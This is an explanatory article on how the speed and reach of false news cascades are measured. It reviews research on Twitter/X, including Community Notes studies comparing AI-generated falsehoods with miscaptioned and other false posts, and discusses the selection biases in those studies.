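# How Much Generative AI Changes the Speed and Reach of False News

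## What is a false news cascade, and how are its speed and reach measured?

False news is a claim presented as fact that fact-checkers have found to be false, whether or not the person who posted it meant to deceive. For most of its history, people made it by hand. Since about 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Many people soon worried that falsehoods made this way would spread further, faster or in much greater numbers than older ones. Most of the terms used to study whether this is happening come from research on Twitter, which became X in 2023, and many of them are older than the models.

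An AI-generated falsehood is false news in which a generative model made all or most of the text, image, audio or video. A generated picture that its maker openly labels as fantasy doesn't qualify, because it misleads nobody about the facts. Many falsehoods involve no model, including those that use miscaptioned media, which are authentic images or video that someone presents with a false time, place or meaning. For example, a photograph of a ten-year-old flood posted as this morning's costs nothing to produce and passes every test of authenticity, because the photograph is real. Any fair estimate of what AI adds has to compare AI-generated falsehoods with equally cheap tricks.

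### Rumours, cascades and their shapes

When a user posts a claim, other users can repost it to their own followers, some of whom repost it again. The original post and all the reposts that descend from it form a tree, called a cascade. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) distinguishes a cascade from a rumour, which is the claim itself as it circulates. One rumour can have many cascades. If ten people post a claim independently and nobody reposts it, the rumour has ten cascades of one post each. If two people post a different claim and each post draws a hundred reposts, that rumour has two cascades of 101 posts each. The paper's abstract describes its data as about 126,000 "stories", but the main text makes clear that these are cascades.

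Four numbers describe a cascade's form. Its size is the number of posts in it, counting the original. Its depth is the number of reposting steps from the original to the most distant repost, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of posts at any one depth. Its structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) introduced this measure to distinguish a single large broadcast from a long run of person-to-person sharing.

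The average distance between posts in a cascade depends on how the reposts are connected. In a star of five posts, four people repost the original directly. Four of the ten possible pairs (the original with each repost) are one step apart, and the other six are two steps apart, because the path between two reposts runs through the original. The distances add up to 16, so the average is 1.6. In a chain of five posts, each person reposts from the one before. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart, and one is four steps apart. These distances add up to 20, so the average is 2.0.

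| Five-post cascade | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: four direct reposts | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Chain: each repost follows from the last | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Relay: one direct repost, then three reposts of that repost | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |

The scores of 1.6 and 2.0 are close only because the trees are small. With 100 posts, a star scores 1.98, and its score stays below 2 at any size, while a chain of 100 posts scores 33.7.

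Structural virality ignores which post came first, as the relay in the last row shows. If an obscure account posts a claim, a celebrity reposts it, and three people repost it from the celebrity, the structural virality is the same as for the star. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) raises this objection and proposes a measure that accounts for the direction of flow. Direction matters for false news because a falsehood that a famous account picks up from a stranger is a different problem from one that the famous account started.

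Comparing these numbers across groups of posts can also mislead, because larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) describes how Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander dealt with this by matching true and false stories that had reached the same number of people before comparing the shapes of their cascades. A comparison of AI-generated falsehoods with other falsehoods also needs to match cascades by size.

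### Reach and speed

Reach is how many people a post gets to. The most direct measure is views (also called impressions), which count how often the post appeared on a screen. Reposts are a rougher measure. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 6,757 posts from 2023 that X users had publicly corrected. Two days after the correction, the posts had on average 1,975 reposts and 2.73 million views, or nearly 1,400 views for every repost, so counting only reposts misses nearly all of the audience. Views are weak evidence of influence, though, because the person may not have read or believed the post, while a repost is at least a deliberate act.

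One way to measure speed is to record how long a cascade takes to reach a given number of people or a given depth, as Vosoughi and colleagues did in minutes. Another is to use the half-life, the time by which a post has received half of the reposts it will get in a stated period. Two studies can correctly report different half-lives for the same post if they use different periods. For example, if a post collects 600 reposts on its first day and 200 more over the rest of the week, it reaches its one-day half-life at the 300th repost and its one-week half-life at the 400th.

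Response time is the time between a post's publication and the public appearance of a correction, label or removal. The correction window is the period in which a correction can still prevent a stated share of the post's spread. If the post's half-life is five hours, a correction that appears at hour five can prevent at most half of the reposts, and only if everyone who sees the correction stops sharing the post.

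### Infectiousness

A simple model of what produces a cascade's size, reach and speed starts with infectiousness (R), the average number of further reposts that each post or repost causes. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) calls this quantity the branching factor. Epidemiologists use a closely related measure for the number of people one patient infects.

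Suppose each post in a cascade causes R reposts on average. The original post causes R reposts, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected size of the whole cascade is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … . When R is below 1, the cascade dies out and the sum equals 1/(1 − R), which gives an expected size of 2 posts when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade that doesn't die out early can keep growing until few people are left who haven't seen it.

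The average cascade grows more steeply as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a post to the average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 posts to 20. So if generative models made falsehoods slightly more shareable, the effect could be negligible for most claims but large for the few that already spread well.

R is roughly the number of people who see each repost multiplied by the chance that any one of them passes it on, so it can change even when the claim doesn't. A more striking image may raise the chance of sharing, and a feed that shows the post to more people raises R even if the image stays the same.

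Do real cascades behave like this? Approximately. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, rebuilt 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of web links from October 2010. In both collections the average number of reposts per post stayed roughly constant over many generations, at 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. (The second figure probably describes livelier material than usual, since the sampling favoured large cascades.)

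The original post did not fit the pattern. It caused more reposts than later posts did, partly because neither collection included posts that nobody had retweeted. If the original causes R₀ reposts on average and every later post causes R, the expected size of the cascade becomes 1 + R₀/(1 − R). A claim that is not especially contagious can therefore still start a large cascade if a popular account posts it. If that post draws 1,000 direct reposts and R is 0.5, the expected size is about 2,000 posts.

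Rizoiu and colleagues add time to this arithmetic with a Hawkes process, a model in which each post raises the rate of new posts for a while and the effect then fades. R is the total number of reposts that one post sets off, and how quickly the effect fades determines when they come. So one falsehood can finish spreading in an hour while another with the same R takes a week. In a small sample of cascades of between 100 and 1,000 posts, Goel and colleagues found that some ended in less than an hour and others took three days, with no consistent link between speed and structural virality. Evidence that AI-generated falsehoods spread faster would therefore not show that they also spread further.

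### Heavy tails

Few cascades are close to the expected size. In the simplest version of the model, where reposts arrive independently and at random, R = 0.9 gives an average cascade of ten posts, but 41% of original posts are never reposted.

Most cascades are very small, and a few are very large. Goel and colleagues examined about a billion Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012 that spread links to news, videos, images and petitions. The average size was 1.3 posts. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large cascades are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around the average.

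The 2018 collection of fact-checked rumours shows the same pattern. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, reanalysed it and found that 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 cascades, or two thirds, had no retweets. The collection holds about 4.5 million tweets, an average of 36 posts per cascade, or about 105 for the third that had retweets. Selection is surely part of the reason the average is 36 here and 1.3 in the larger study. A rumour entered the 2018 collection only if a fact-checking organisation had investigated it and someone had replied to a tweet with a link to a fact-checking site, and neither is likely to happen to a claim that nobody has noticed.

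Goel, Watts and Goldstein studied seven online settings in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012) and found that most adoptions, counting the originals, were in small cascades. At an average cascade size of 1.3, ten of every thirteen posts are originals. Large cascades matter because they account for most of the further spread of claims that have already attracted notice, which are the claims sampled in studies of false news.

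Those large cascades also usually reached their audience through one account with a huge following, rather than through long chains of reposts. Among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, Goel and colleagues found a median structural virality below 3, barely above the value for a pure broadcast.

All this makes comparisons unreliable. In a study of a few hundred AI-generated posts, perhaps two or three will have spread widely, and the average will depend on them. The median is more stable, but it describes posts that barely spread.

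### What a repost tree leaves out

Measuring a cascade's depth, breadth and structural virality requires knowing who got a post from whom, and this is usually unknown. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* (Liang, Fung and colleagues, 2019) explains that when user B sees a tweet because user A retweeted it, and then retweets it too, Twitter's data link B directly to the original author and don't show that B got the tweet through A. In data of this kind, every cascade looks like a star, with each retweet connected directly to the original tweet.

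Researchers fill the gap with assumptions, commonly that people repost from an account they follow and, if several of those accounts have shared the post, from the one that did so most recently. Using a rule of this type, Liang and colleagues estimated that 91% of 12.4 million Ebola retweets came directly from the original tweet. Goel and colleagues checked their own version against tweets in which users had credited a source, and estimated that it was about 95% accurate for 2011 and 2012, when Twitter's feed was still essentially a chronological list of posts from followed accounts.

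Recommendation algorithms now choose much of what people see in their feeds. According to DeVerna and colleagues, at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts that the user does not follow. People spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Someone who sees a recommended falsehood and scrolls on adds a view but does not appear in the repost tree. If they repost it instead, researchers cannot use the old rule to find their parent in the tree.

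To test how much the assumptions matter, DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt 28,062 of the fact-checked cascades many times. Each time, they picked the source of every repost at random, with odds that favoured accounts with many followers and accounts that had recently shared the post. In cascades of more than about 100 posts, the resulting links had less than a fifth overlap with those produced by the 2018 method. They do not claim that their method is more accurate, since no record of the true paths exists to test it against. Even a platform's internal logs would not settle this, because a user may have seen the same post from three people before sharing it.

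Size, views, the timing of reposts and the average R over a whole cascade do not depend on these guesses. The average R is unaffected because each repost counts once, whichever post it came from. Claims that AI-generated falsehoods travel by deeper or more viral paths are therefore much less well supported than claims about how many people they reach or how soon.

### How Community Notes works

Most later studies draw their data from Community Notes, X's system of corrections written by users. Any contributor can propose a note on a post that seems misleading, and other contributors rate whether the note is helpful. An algorithm estimates the raters' viewpoints from their ratings and gives a high score only to notes that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. X displays a note under the post once its score passes a threshold. Of 40,078 posts with a proposed note that Slaughter and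 colleagues tracked in spring 2023, only 16.9% had one displayed. The resulting samples miss falsehoods that nobody noticed or cared enough to write about. Studies that require a displayed note also miss falsehoods for which no note won support from raters with differing viewpoints.

### Three ways AI could matter

The total spread of false news is the number of cascades multiplied by their average size, minus the spread that corrections prevent. Generative AI could affect each of these three quantities separately.

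Generative AI could make individual cascades larger or faster by raising R, persuading people with large followings to repost, or shortening the half-life. It could also increase the number of cascades without changing their size or speed. In the simple model, doubling the number of cascades doubles the total spread, as does raising R from 0.9 to 0.95. In practice, the gain from additional cascades may be smaller. Gleeson and colleagues found that their data best fit a model of limited attention, in which people who follow more accounts are less likely to repost any given message. Many new falsehoods would compete for the same readers, partly with one another.

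Finally, generative AI could weaken corrections, which prevent further spread by lowering R for later reposts. If AI-generated falsehoods are harder to recognise, or too numerous for the people who write and rate notes to handle, corrections will come later or persuade fewer readers. A falsehood could then reach a larger audience even if people were no more inclined to share it.

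## How did false news spread before generative AI?

Research on false news from before generative AI usually starts with Vosoughi and colleagues' 2018 study, and much later work reuses its data or disputes its conclusions. The study covers roughly 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people spread 2,448 rumours. At least one of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had investigated each rumour. When two organisations had checked the same rumour, their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time, and none rated a rumour true that another had rated false.

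The researchers started with 500,000 tweets that linked to one of the six sites and kept direct replies whose linked article matched the original tweet. They then searched Twitter's full archive for every other original tweet with the same image, link or text, and removed accounts that appeared to be automated.

### Farther and faster

False news spread further than true news in every subject category, and political falsehoods spread furthest. The figures below come from the supplement to Vosoughi and colleagues' paper, or are calculated by dividing numbers in it. They exclude rumours that the fact-checkers rated as a mixture of true and false.

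| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | 1,699 | 490 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades per rumour | 49 | 50 |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 25% |
| Average people per cascade | 43 | 8 |
| Largest cascade (people) | 46,895 | 1,649 |

True and false rumours had almost the same number of cascades per rumour. False news spread more widely in this collection only because its cascades were larger, about five times the size of those for true news on average.

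According to the paper, the top 1% of false cascades "routinely" reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. These figures count only people who posted or retweeted the rumour, not everyone who saw it. The 100,000 figure is high, since the largest false cascade had fewer than 50,000 people even with automated accounts included.

The best-known result is that true news took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten reposts. But the largest true cascade had 1,649 people, so the sixfold figure is based on the few true cascades that ended between 1,500 and 1,649. Those cascades were more than 90% complete when they passed 1,500 people, and reposts usually come slowly by then. The largest false cascade was only 3% complete at the same point. Much of the sixfold gap in speed may therefore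 be due to a difference in size.

People who spread false news had fewer followers than people who spread true news, were less active, and had newer accounts, so the popularity of their accounts does not explain the gap. Vosoughi and colleagues also modelled 3.7 million occasions on which a user could have retweeted a rumour. False rumours were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for the original poster's account age, activity, followers, followed accounts and verified status.

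That figure is an odds ratio of 1.71, and the comparison group includes mixed rumours as well as true ones. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare. If users retweet true rumours 1% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 means they retweet false ones about 1.7% of the time. If they retweet true rumours half the time, it means they retweet false ones 63% of the time, an increase of only about a quarter.

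### Which stories enter the data

The fact-checkers' choice of rumours affects the sample of true stories more than the sample of false ones. Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a true claim unless somebody doubts it, so an ordinary report of an election result would probably never enter the data. The study therefore compares false claims with true claims that sounded doubtful, and can't show whether false news outperforms ordinary journalism.

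Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address the selection problem with a second sample. They ran a rumour-detection program on about 3 million English-language tweets from the second half of 2016, and three students investigated what it found. After discarding false alarms and anything the six fact-checking organisations had already checked, they had 169 rumours and 13,240 cascades. False rumours again spread further than true ones, although the cascades were much smaller. The largest false cascade included 1,565 people and the largest true one 128. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices did not create the result, but some selection remains because the program could only detect stories that had already begun to spread.

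The result reverses when ordinary users choose what to check. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) examined posts from Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, whose contributors could mark a post as misleading or not misleading. Posts marked as misleading received an estimated 37% fewer retweets than those marked as not misleading. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found a difference in the same direction both before and after the programme expanded, and it remained after controls for the influence of the post's author.

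The most likely explanation is again the comparison group. Contributors may favour posts from influential accounts, and a post that someone defends as accurate has probably already attracted a lot of attention. So whether false news appears to spread more or less than true news depends heavily on who picked the true news. The same problem affects any study that uses Community Notes data to compare AI-generated falsehoods with other posts.

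There is little evidence from beyond Twitter. Vosoughi and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Friggeri and others of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours received more shares each than false ones and cascade depth hardly differed. They discount it because it was smaller, ended before false news grew after 2013, and counted shares per rumour. The last objection seems the strongest, because shares per rumour mix the number of cascades with their size, so a true rumour could come out ahead only because more people posted it independently. Still, the Facebook result is a reason not to assume that the Twitter finding holds everywhere.

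Two studies from about the same period compared the spread of dubious stories with that of fact-checks. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found that during the 2017 French presidential election, fake stories were shared an average of 27.3 times each and debunkings 7.1 times. But the fake stories accounted for only 4,888 of the 60 million tweets collected, or about one in 12,000. In the United States, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, compared 389,569 articles from 120 low-credibility websites with 15,053 articles from fact-checking sites. The two groups had almost identical distributions of popularity.

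False stories may also return more often after they fade. In *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025) studied about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories. They linked reappearance to both how false and how ambiguous a story was. Researchers who track one cascade at a time miss these later waves.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

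The 2018 paper also reported that false news spread more deeply, more broadly and with higher structural virality than true news. This suggested that false news spread differently, from person to person rather than by broadcast. Juul and Ugander tested that idea on the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). To remove the effect of size, they paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false cascade of exactly the same size and dropped any without a match.

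An invented example shows how matching cascades by size affects a comparison of their depth. Suppose every cascade of ten posts has a depth of 2 and every cascade of 100 posts has a depth of 4, whether the content is true or false. The true collection has three small cascades and one large one, so its average depth is 2.5. The false collection has four of each, so its average is 3. The false average is higher only because a larger share of the false cascades are large. Matching selects three small false cascades and one large one, which lowers the false average to 2.5, the same as the true average.

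In the real data, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared once the sizes were equal. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, the slides for a talk on the work, Juul also attributes the difference in speed to size. The differences in shape remained, however, when Juul and Ugander applied the same method to the collection of videos, images, news and petitions that Goel and colleagues had studied.

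Why should equal size mean equal shape? In the simplest branching model, where each post draws reposts independently and at random with average R, the answer is exact. A cascade of three posts is either a star, in which the original draws two reposts, or a chain, in which it draws one and that repost draws another. The probabilities are:

- Star: e^(−3R) × R²/2
- Chain: e^(−3R) × R²

R affects how often three-post cascades occur, but the chain is twice as likely as the star at any value of R. The probability of a particular tree of n posts is e^(−nR) × R^(n−1), divided by a number that depends only on the tree's shape, so the ratio of the probabilities of any two trees of the same size doesn't depend on R.

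Juul makes the same argument with a model of disease. Any outbreak that infects four people, counting the first case, involves three transmissions and four recoveries. Infectiousness changes how likely those events are but not their order, and the order determines the transmission tree. Juul simulated 30,000 cascades at each of two levels of infectiousness. As expected, the differences between sets disappeared after matching by size if the same model had produced both, and remained if two different models had.

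The cancellation holds only if the original post follows the same rule as later ones. If the original post draws R₀ reposts on average and later posts draw R, the ratio of stars to chains among three-post cascades is R₀/(2R). So if false news depended unusually heavily on one big first broadcast, it would still look different from true news after matching. It did not, which is mild evidence that true and false rumours relied on broadcasts to a similar degree.

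The remaining difference between false and true news is in infectiousness, and it may be small. Dividing all reposts by all posts in the 2018 data gives an average R of about 0.98 for false news and 0.88 for true news. In the branching model, an 11% difference at that level produces cascades five times as large. These values are rough because a few enormous cascades dominate the false-news average, but they show that the famous result requires little extra sharing.

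A platform that looked only at the shape of a 100-post story's repost tree would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the story was true. Ugander told Stanford News that restraining accounts with large followings or flagging long chains of reposts would slow true and false news equally.

Some results conflict with this. *Contrasting Misinformation and Real-Information Dissemination Network Structures on Social Media* rebuilt the retweet networks of individual tweets about the Zika virus in 2016 and found that every network measure differed between misinformation and accurate information. Misinformation networks were denser because people tended to retweet misinformation when their friends had. But density usually changes with network size, so the networks need to be matched for size in the same way before comparing them can show much about the effect of truth.

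Networks that combine many stories may be more informative than the sharing tree of a single story. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that accounts spreading fake and extremely biased right-wing news formed more densely connected networks than those spreading traditional news. However, this finding describes a community of users, and a true story shared in the same community would produce a similar pattern.

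Juul and Ugander also used the repost paths that Vosoughi and colleagues had inferred, and errors in those paths could have hidden real differences in shape.

### Why people shared falsehoods more

Vosoughi and colleagues proposed that false news spreads because it is more novel. To test this, they sampled about 25,000 tweets that 4,769 users could have seen from accounts they followed in the 60 days before they retweeted a rumour. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. They then measured how far each rumour's mixture was from that of the earlier tweets from accounts the user followed.

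Information uniqueness, one of the study's three measures of novelty, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the topic mixtures of a rumour and a user's feed. If the feed is 80% sport and 20% politics, a rumour with the same mixture scores 0, one that is 20% sport and 80% politics scores 0.53, and one about neither subject scores 1. False rumours scored higher than true ones on all three measures. Replies to false rumours also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

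The test supports a weaker claim than the one usually drawn from it, and Vosoughi and colleagues themselves say that they cannot claim novelty causes retweets. All the users in the sample had retweeted the rumour, so the test cannot compare them with people who saw it and did not retweet it. The sample averages about five earlier tweets per user, which gives a very rough picture of two months on Twitter. The model also measures how new the subject is, so a surprising lie about a familiar politician could score low for novelty.

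Later work on emotion casts some doubt on the explanation. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) analysed the emotional wording of replies in the same collection and found that larger cascades went with positive wording for false rumours and negative wording for true ones. Compared with its effect on true rumours, a one-standard-deviation increase in positive wording went with false cascades that were 61% larger and lasted 38% longer.

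Words of trust, anticipation and anger were associated with wider spread of false rumours relative to true ones. Words of surprise, fear and disgust had a weaker, opposite association, which fits poorly with the novelty explanation. Surprise is more common in replies to false news, but if it were the reason people shared false news, the most surprising falsehoods should have had the largest advantage over true news.

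Neither study establishes the cause, because replies come after a post has begun to spread. A falsehood that reaches a wide and friendly audience may collect more positive replies because it spread, rather than spreading because of those replies. Pröllochs and colleagues report only associations. Neither study casts doubt on the finding that people passed on false rumours more readily, but the reasons remain uncertain.

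### Bots before language models

Many people at the time blamed social bots, which are accounts that software runs to post and repost automatically. Vosoughi and colleagues used a detection program to score each account from 0 to 1, and removed the 13.2% of accounts that scored 0.5 or more. When they restored the bots, both true and false cascades were larger, and false news still spread further. They concluded that bots accelerated both about equally, so human choices explain why false news spread further than true news.

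The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The supplement reports that removing bots reduced cascade size by 26% for false news and 24% for true news, but these are percentages of the average logarithm of size. If bots had enlarged both kinds of cascade by the same proportion, removing them would have lowered the average logarithm by the same amount. It fell by 0.106 for false news and 0.060 for true news, so bots seem to have enlarged false cascades somewhat more. But the difference between true and false news persists without bots, so they can't account for it.

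Shao and colleagues used a later version of the same detector and found that bots played a larger role. They collected 13.6 million tweets linking to the 120 low-credibility sites between May 2016 and March 2017. In a sample of accounts that had shared such links, 6% were probably bots, and these produced 31% of the tweets. Of the most active spreaders, 33% were probably bots. Bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned users with large followings. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted articles from bots almost as often as articles from other people.

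This is solid evidence that bots were active, but weaker evidence that they made articles popular. The analysis of timing covered only the 1,000 most viral articles, so it can't show how many others bots promoted without success. Shao and colleagues also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network, and found that removing the accounts most likely to be bots would eliminate most links to low-credibility articles. That calculation assumes that nobody else would have shared the articles instead. Removing the most influential accounts, most of which were not bots, was even more effective. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the most prolific spreaders included pundits with large followings, media outlets and influencers.

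The two bot studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Vosoughi and colleagues measured how much bots enlarged the average cascade. Shao and colleagues counted all tweets that linked to an article, including new original posts, and found single accounts that posted the same article hundreds or even thousands of times. Each new post starts another cascade, however small. So an account can produce a large share of the tweets about a falsehood while adding little to the size of any one cascade.

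## Do AI-generated falsehoods reach more people than other falsehoods?

On X, AI-generated falsehoods probably reach slightly more people than other falsehoods. Two large studies have compared them directly, and in both the AI-generated ones spread more on average. Both studies took their posts from Community Notes, so they cover only posts that users noticed and objected to. Differences in how users notice the two kinds of post may explain some of the gap.

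Earlier research lacked a comparison group for AI-generated posts. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, used Community Notes to find 556 posts with AI-generated images or video from December 2022 to September 2023. Together the posts had more than 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million each. That is nearly the same as the average Slaughter and colleagues found for corrected posts of every kind in 2023. The samples differ, because Corsi and colleagues did not require X to have displayed the note, but the large total is not evidence that AI increased the posts' reach. Three joke images (Elon Musk in a puffer jacket, an imaginary Netflix restaurant, and cats that hid a rude message) accounted for about 208 million of the views.

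### Average reach

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. The current version, which adds Demirel as an author, covers 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 on which X displayed a note. The study used a language model, Gemma 3, to identify posts whose notes described them as AI-generated. The model flagged 7.33% of the posts, or about 6,000. Three people checked a sample of these labels and found that 92% were correct on average.

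| Average per post | AI-generated | Other | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 | 16.90% | 15.91% |
| Likes | 14,320 | 9,688 | 47.82% | 19.25% |
| Views | 2.80 million | 2.00 million | 40.19% | 12.28% |

The last column comes from a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary a great deal, as reposts do. It treats AI generation as multiplying the expected count by a fixed factor while other characteristics stay the same:

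log(expected reposts) = a + b × AI + controls

The variable AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for any other. An estimate of b = 0.148 corresponds to a factor of e^0.148, or about 1.16. The controls are the type of media, the post's topic, sentiment, believability and harmfulness, the month, and the author's follower count, number of accounts followed, account age and verified status.

Differences in fame don't explain the gap. Accounts that published AI-generated posts averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the other accounts, and fewer of them were verified.

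The direction of the gaps is consistent across estimates, but the size of the gap in likes depends heavily on the sample and the controls. When Drolsbach and Pröllochs kept only posts that Gemma had labelled with high confidence, the gaps were 16% for reposts, 19% for likes and 10% for views. Based on the standard error, the repost gap is between about 11% and 21%. The first version of the paper, which used a different sample of 91,452 posts and a different labelling model, found 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views.

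A further check added a variable for whether the note's author had marked the post as containing manipulated media. The coefficient for AI rose to the equivalent of 20% more reposts and views, while the coefficient for manipulated media was negative. Most readers would expect an AI-generated fake to carry both labels. Adding the two coefficients gives an estimate of only 12% more reposts and 5% more views for a post with both labels than for a post with neither.

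The averages work out to 0.58 reposts per 1,000 views for AI-generated posts and 0.69 for other posts. In the raw data, people who saw an AI-generated falsehood were therefore less likely to repost it, and it collected more reposts only because more people saw it. After controls, the two rates are nearly equal, with AI-generated posts about 3% ahead. Neither comparison suggests that viewers were much more likely to repost AI-generated falsehoods. X's feed may have shown them to more people. A few enormous posts have a large influence on these ratios, however.

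### The most popular posts

An average can hide what happens among the few posts that spread widely. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines these posts directly using CONVEX, a dataset of 152,266 pairs of a note and the post it describes. Of these pairs, 66,135 concern images and 86,131 concern videos. The notes run to January 2026, a year later than the data used by Drolsbach and Pröllochs. The researchers used keyword rules and Gemma 3 to sort the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media. In a manual check of 600 pairs, they agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images and 87% of those for AI-generated videos.

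Chrysidis and colleagues add up each post's likes, reposts and replies, and call it viral if the total is in the top 1% for its month and type of media. They then calculate a Virality Share for each category c in each month m:

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) ÷ P(c | m)

The score is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the dataset. If AI-generated images are 16% of a month's image posts but 25% of the viral ones, the score is 25/16, or 1.56. A score of 1 means that posts in the category go viral at the same rate as posts overall.

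| | Share of image entries | Virality Share, images | Share of video entries | Virality Share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |

By Bayes' rule, V also equals the chance that a post in the category goes viral divided by the chance that any post does, which is 1% by definition. So about 1.56% of AI-generated images went viral, compared with 0.91% of miscaptioned ones, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio for videos is 1.3. Miscaptioned media is the most useful comparison because it is the easy alternative that people still use most.

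AI-generated images could produce these ratios with less than 1.7 times the audience, because in a heavy-tailed distribution a moderate difference across all posts becomes a larger one at the top. Suppose that each time the required engagement doubles, only a third as many posts meet it. If every AI-generated post then got 40% more engagement than a comparable miscaptioned one, AI-generated posts would be 1.7 times as likely to reach any high engagement threshold. That 40% is close to the raw gap of 48% in likes that Drolsbach and Pröllochs found. Likes are the right figure to compare because the posts they studied had about seven likes for every repost, so a total of likes, reposts and replies is mostly likes, which AI-generated posts attract more readily than reposts or replies.

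The monthly scores are noisy. Of around 2,000 image entries a month, about 20 are viral, and about three of those would be AI-generated if every category went viral at the same rate. One more or one fewer viral AI-generated entry changes the score by about 0.3. AI-generated media was over-represented in most months, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact value of 1.56 deserves little weight. CONVEX also has one entry per note, so a post with several notes can count several times. The scores do not control for how many followers a post's author has.

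The two studies are not independent confirmation of each other, because they draw on the same notes on the same platform for much of the same period, and both rely on Gemma 3 for labels. If Community Notes gives a distorted picture of AI-generated falsehoods, both studies will share the distortion.

### Falsehoods that nobody flagged

The data would be most distorted if people recognised one kind of falsehood more easily than the other. If AI-generated falsehoods are harder to recognise, for example, each must reach more people before somebody writes a note, so those that reach few people never appear in the data.

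An invented example shows how much uneven flagging could matter. People post 1,000 AI-generated falsehoods and 1,000 others. In each group, 900 posts get 10,000 views each and 100 get a million each. Users flag 80% of the million-view posts in both groups. Among the posts with 10,000 views, they flag 20% of the ordinary falsehoods but only 10% of the AI-generated ones.

- The flagged ordinary posts consist of 180 small and 80 large ones, with an average of about 315,000 views.
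- The flagged AI-generated posts consist of 90 small and 80 large ones, with an average of about 476,000 views.

A researcher who had only the flagged posts would report a 51% advantage for AI where none exists. That is larger than any gap Drolsbach and Pröllochs measured.

AI-generated posts in CONVEX received their first note about two hours later than miscaptioned posts did. The delay could inflate their measured reach by keeping small posts out of the sample and by giving the rest longer to spread before a correction.

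Another difference works in the opposite direction. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes on 36% of AI-generated videos reached a settled verdict, compared with about 30% for miscaptioned and edited ones, and that raters judged notes on AI-generated videos helpful more often. A sample restricted to displayed notes, like that of Drolsbach and Pröllochs, would include more AI-generated posts with modest reach, which would lower the average reach of AI-generated posts. Flagged posts alone are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

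Around two thirds of the posts in CONVEX never got a settled verdict, which means that many are posts that one user called misleading but nobody has shown to be false. CONVEX is also missing posts. The supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift* reports 246,311 notes that matched the keywords for images or video, but only 152,266 are in the final dataset. The researchers dropped most of the rest because the post was no longer accessible or, in the image set, had no image attached. The scores are too low if popular AI-generated fakes are more likely than other posts to disappear, and too high if they are less likely to.

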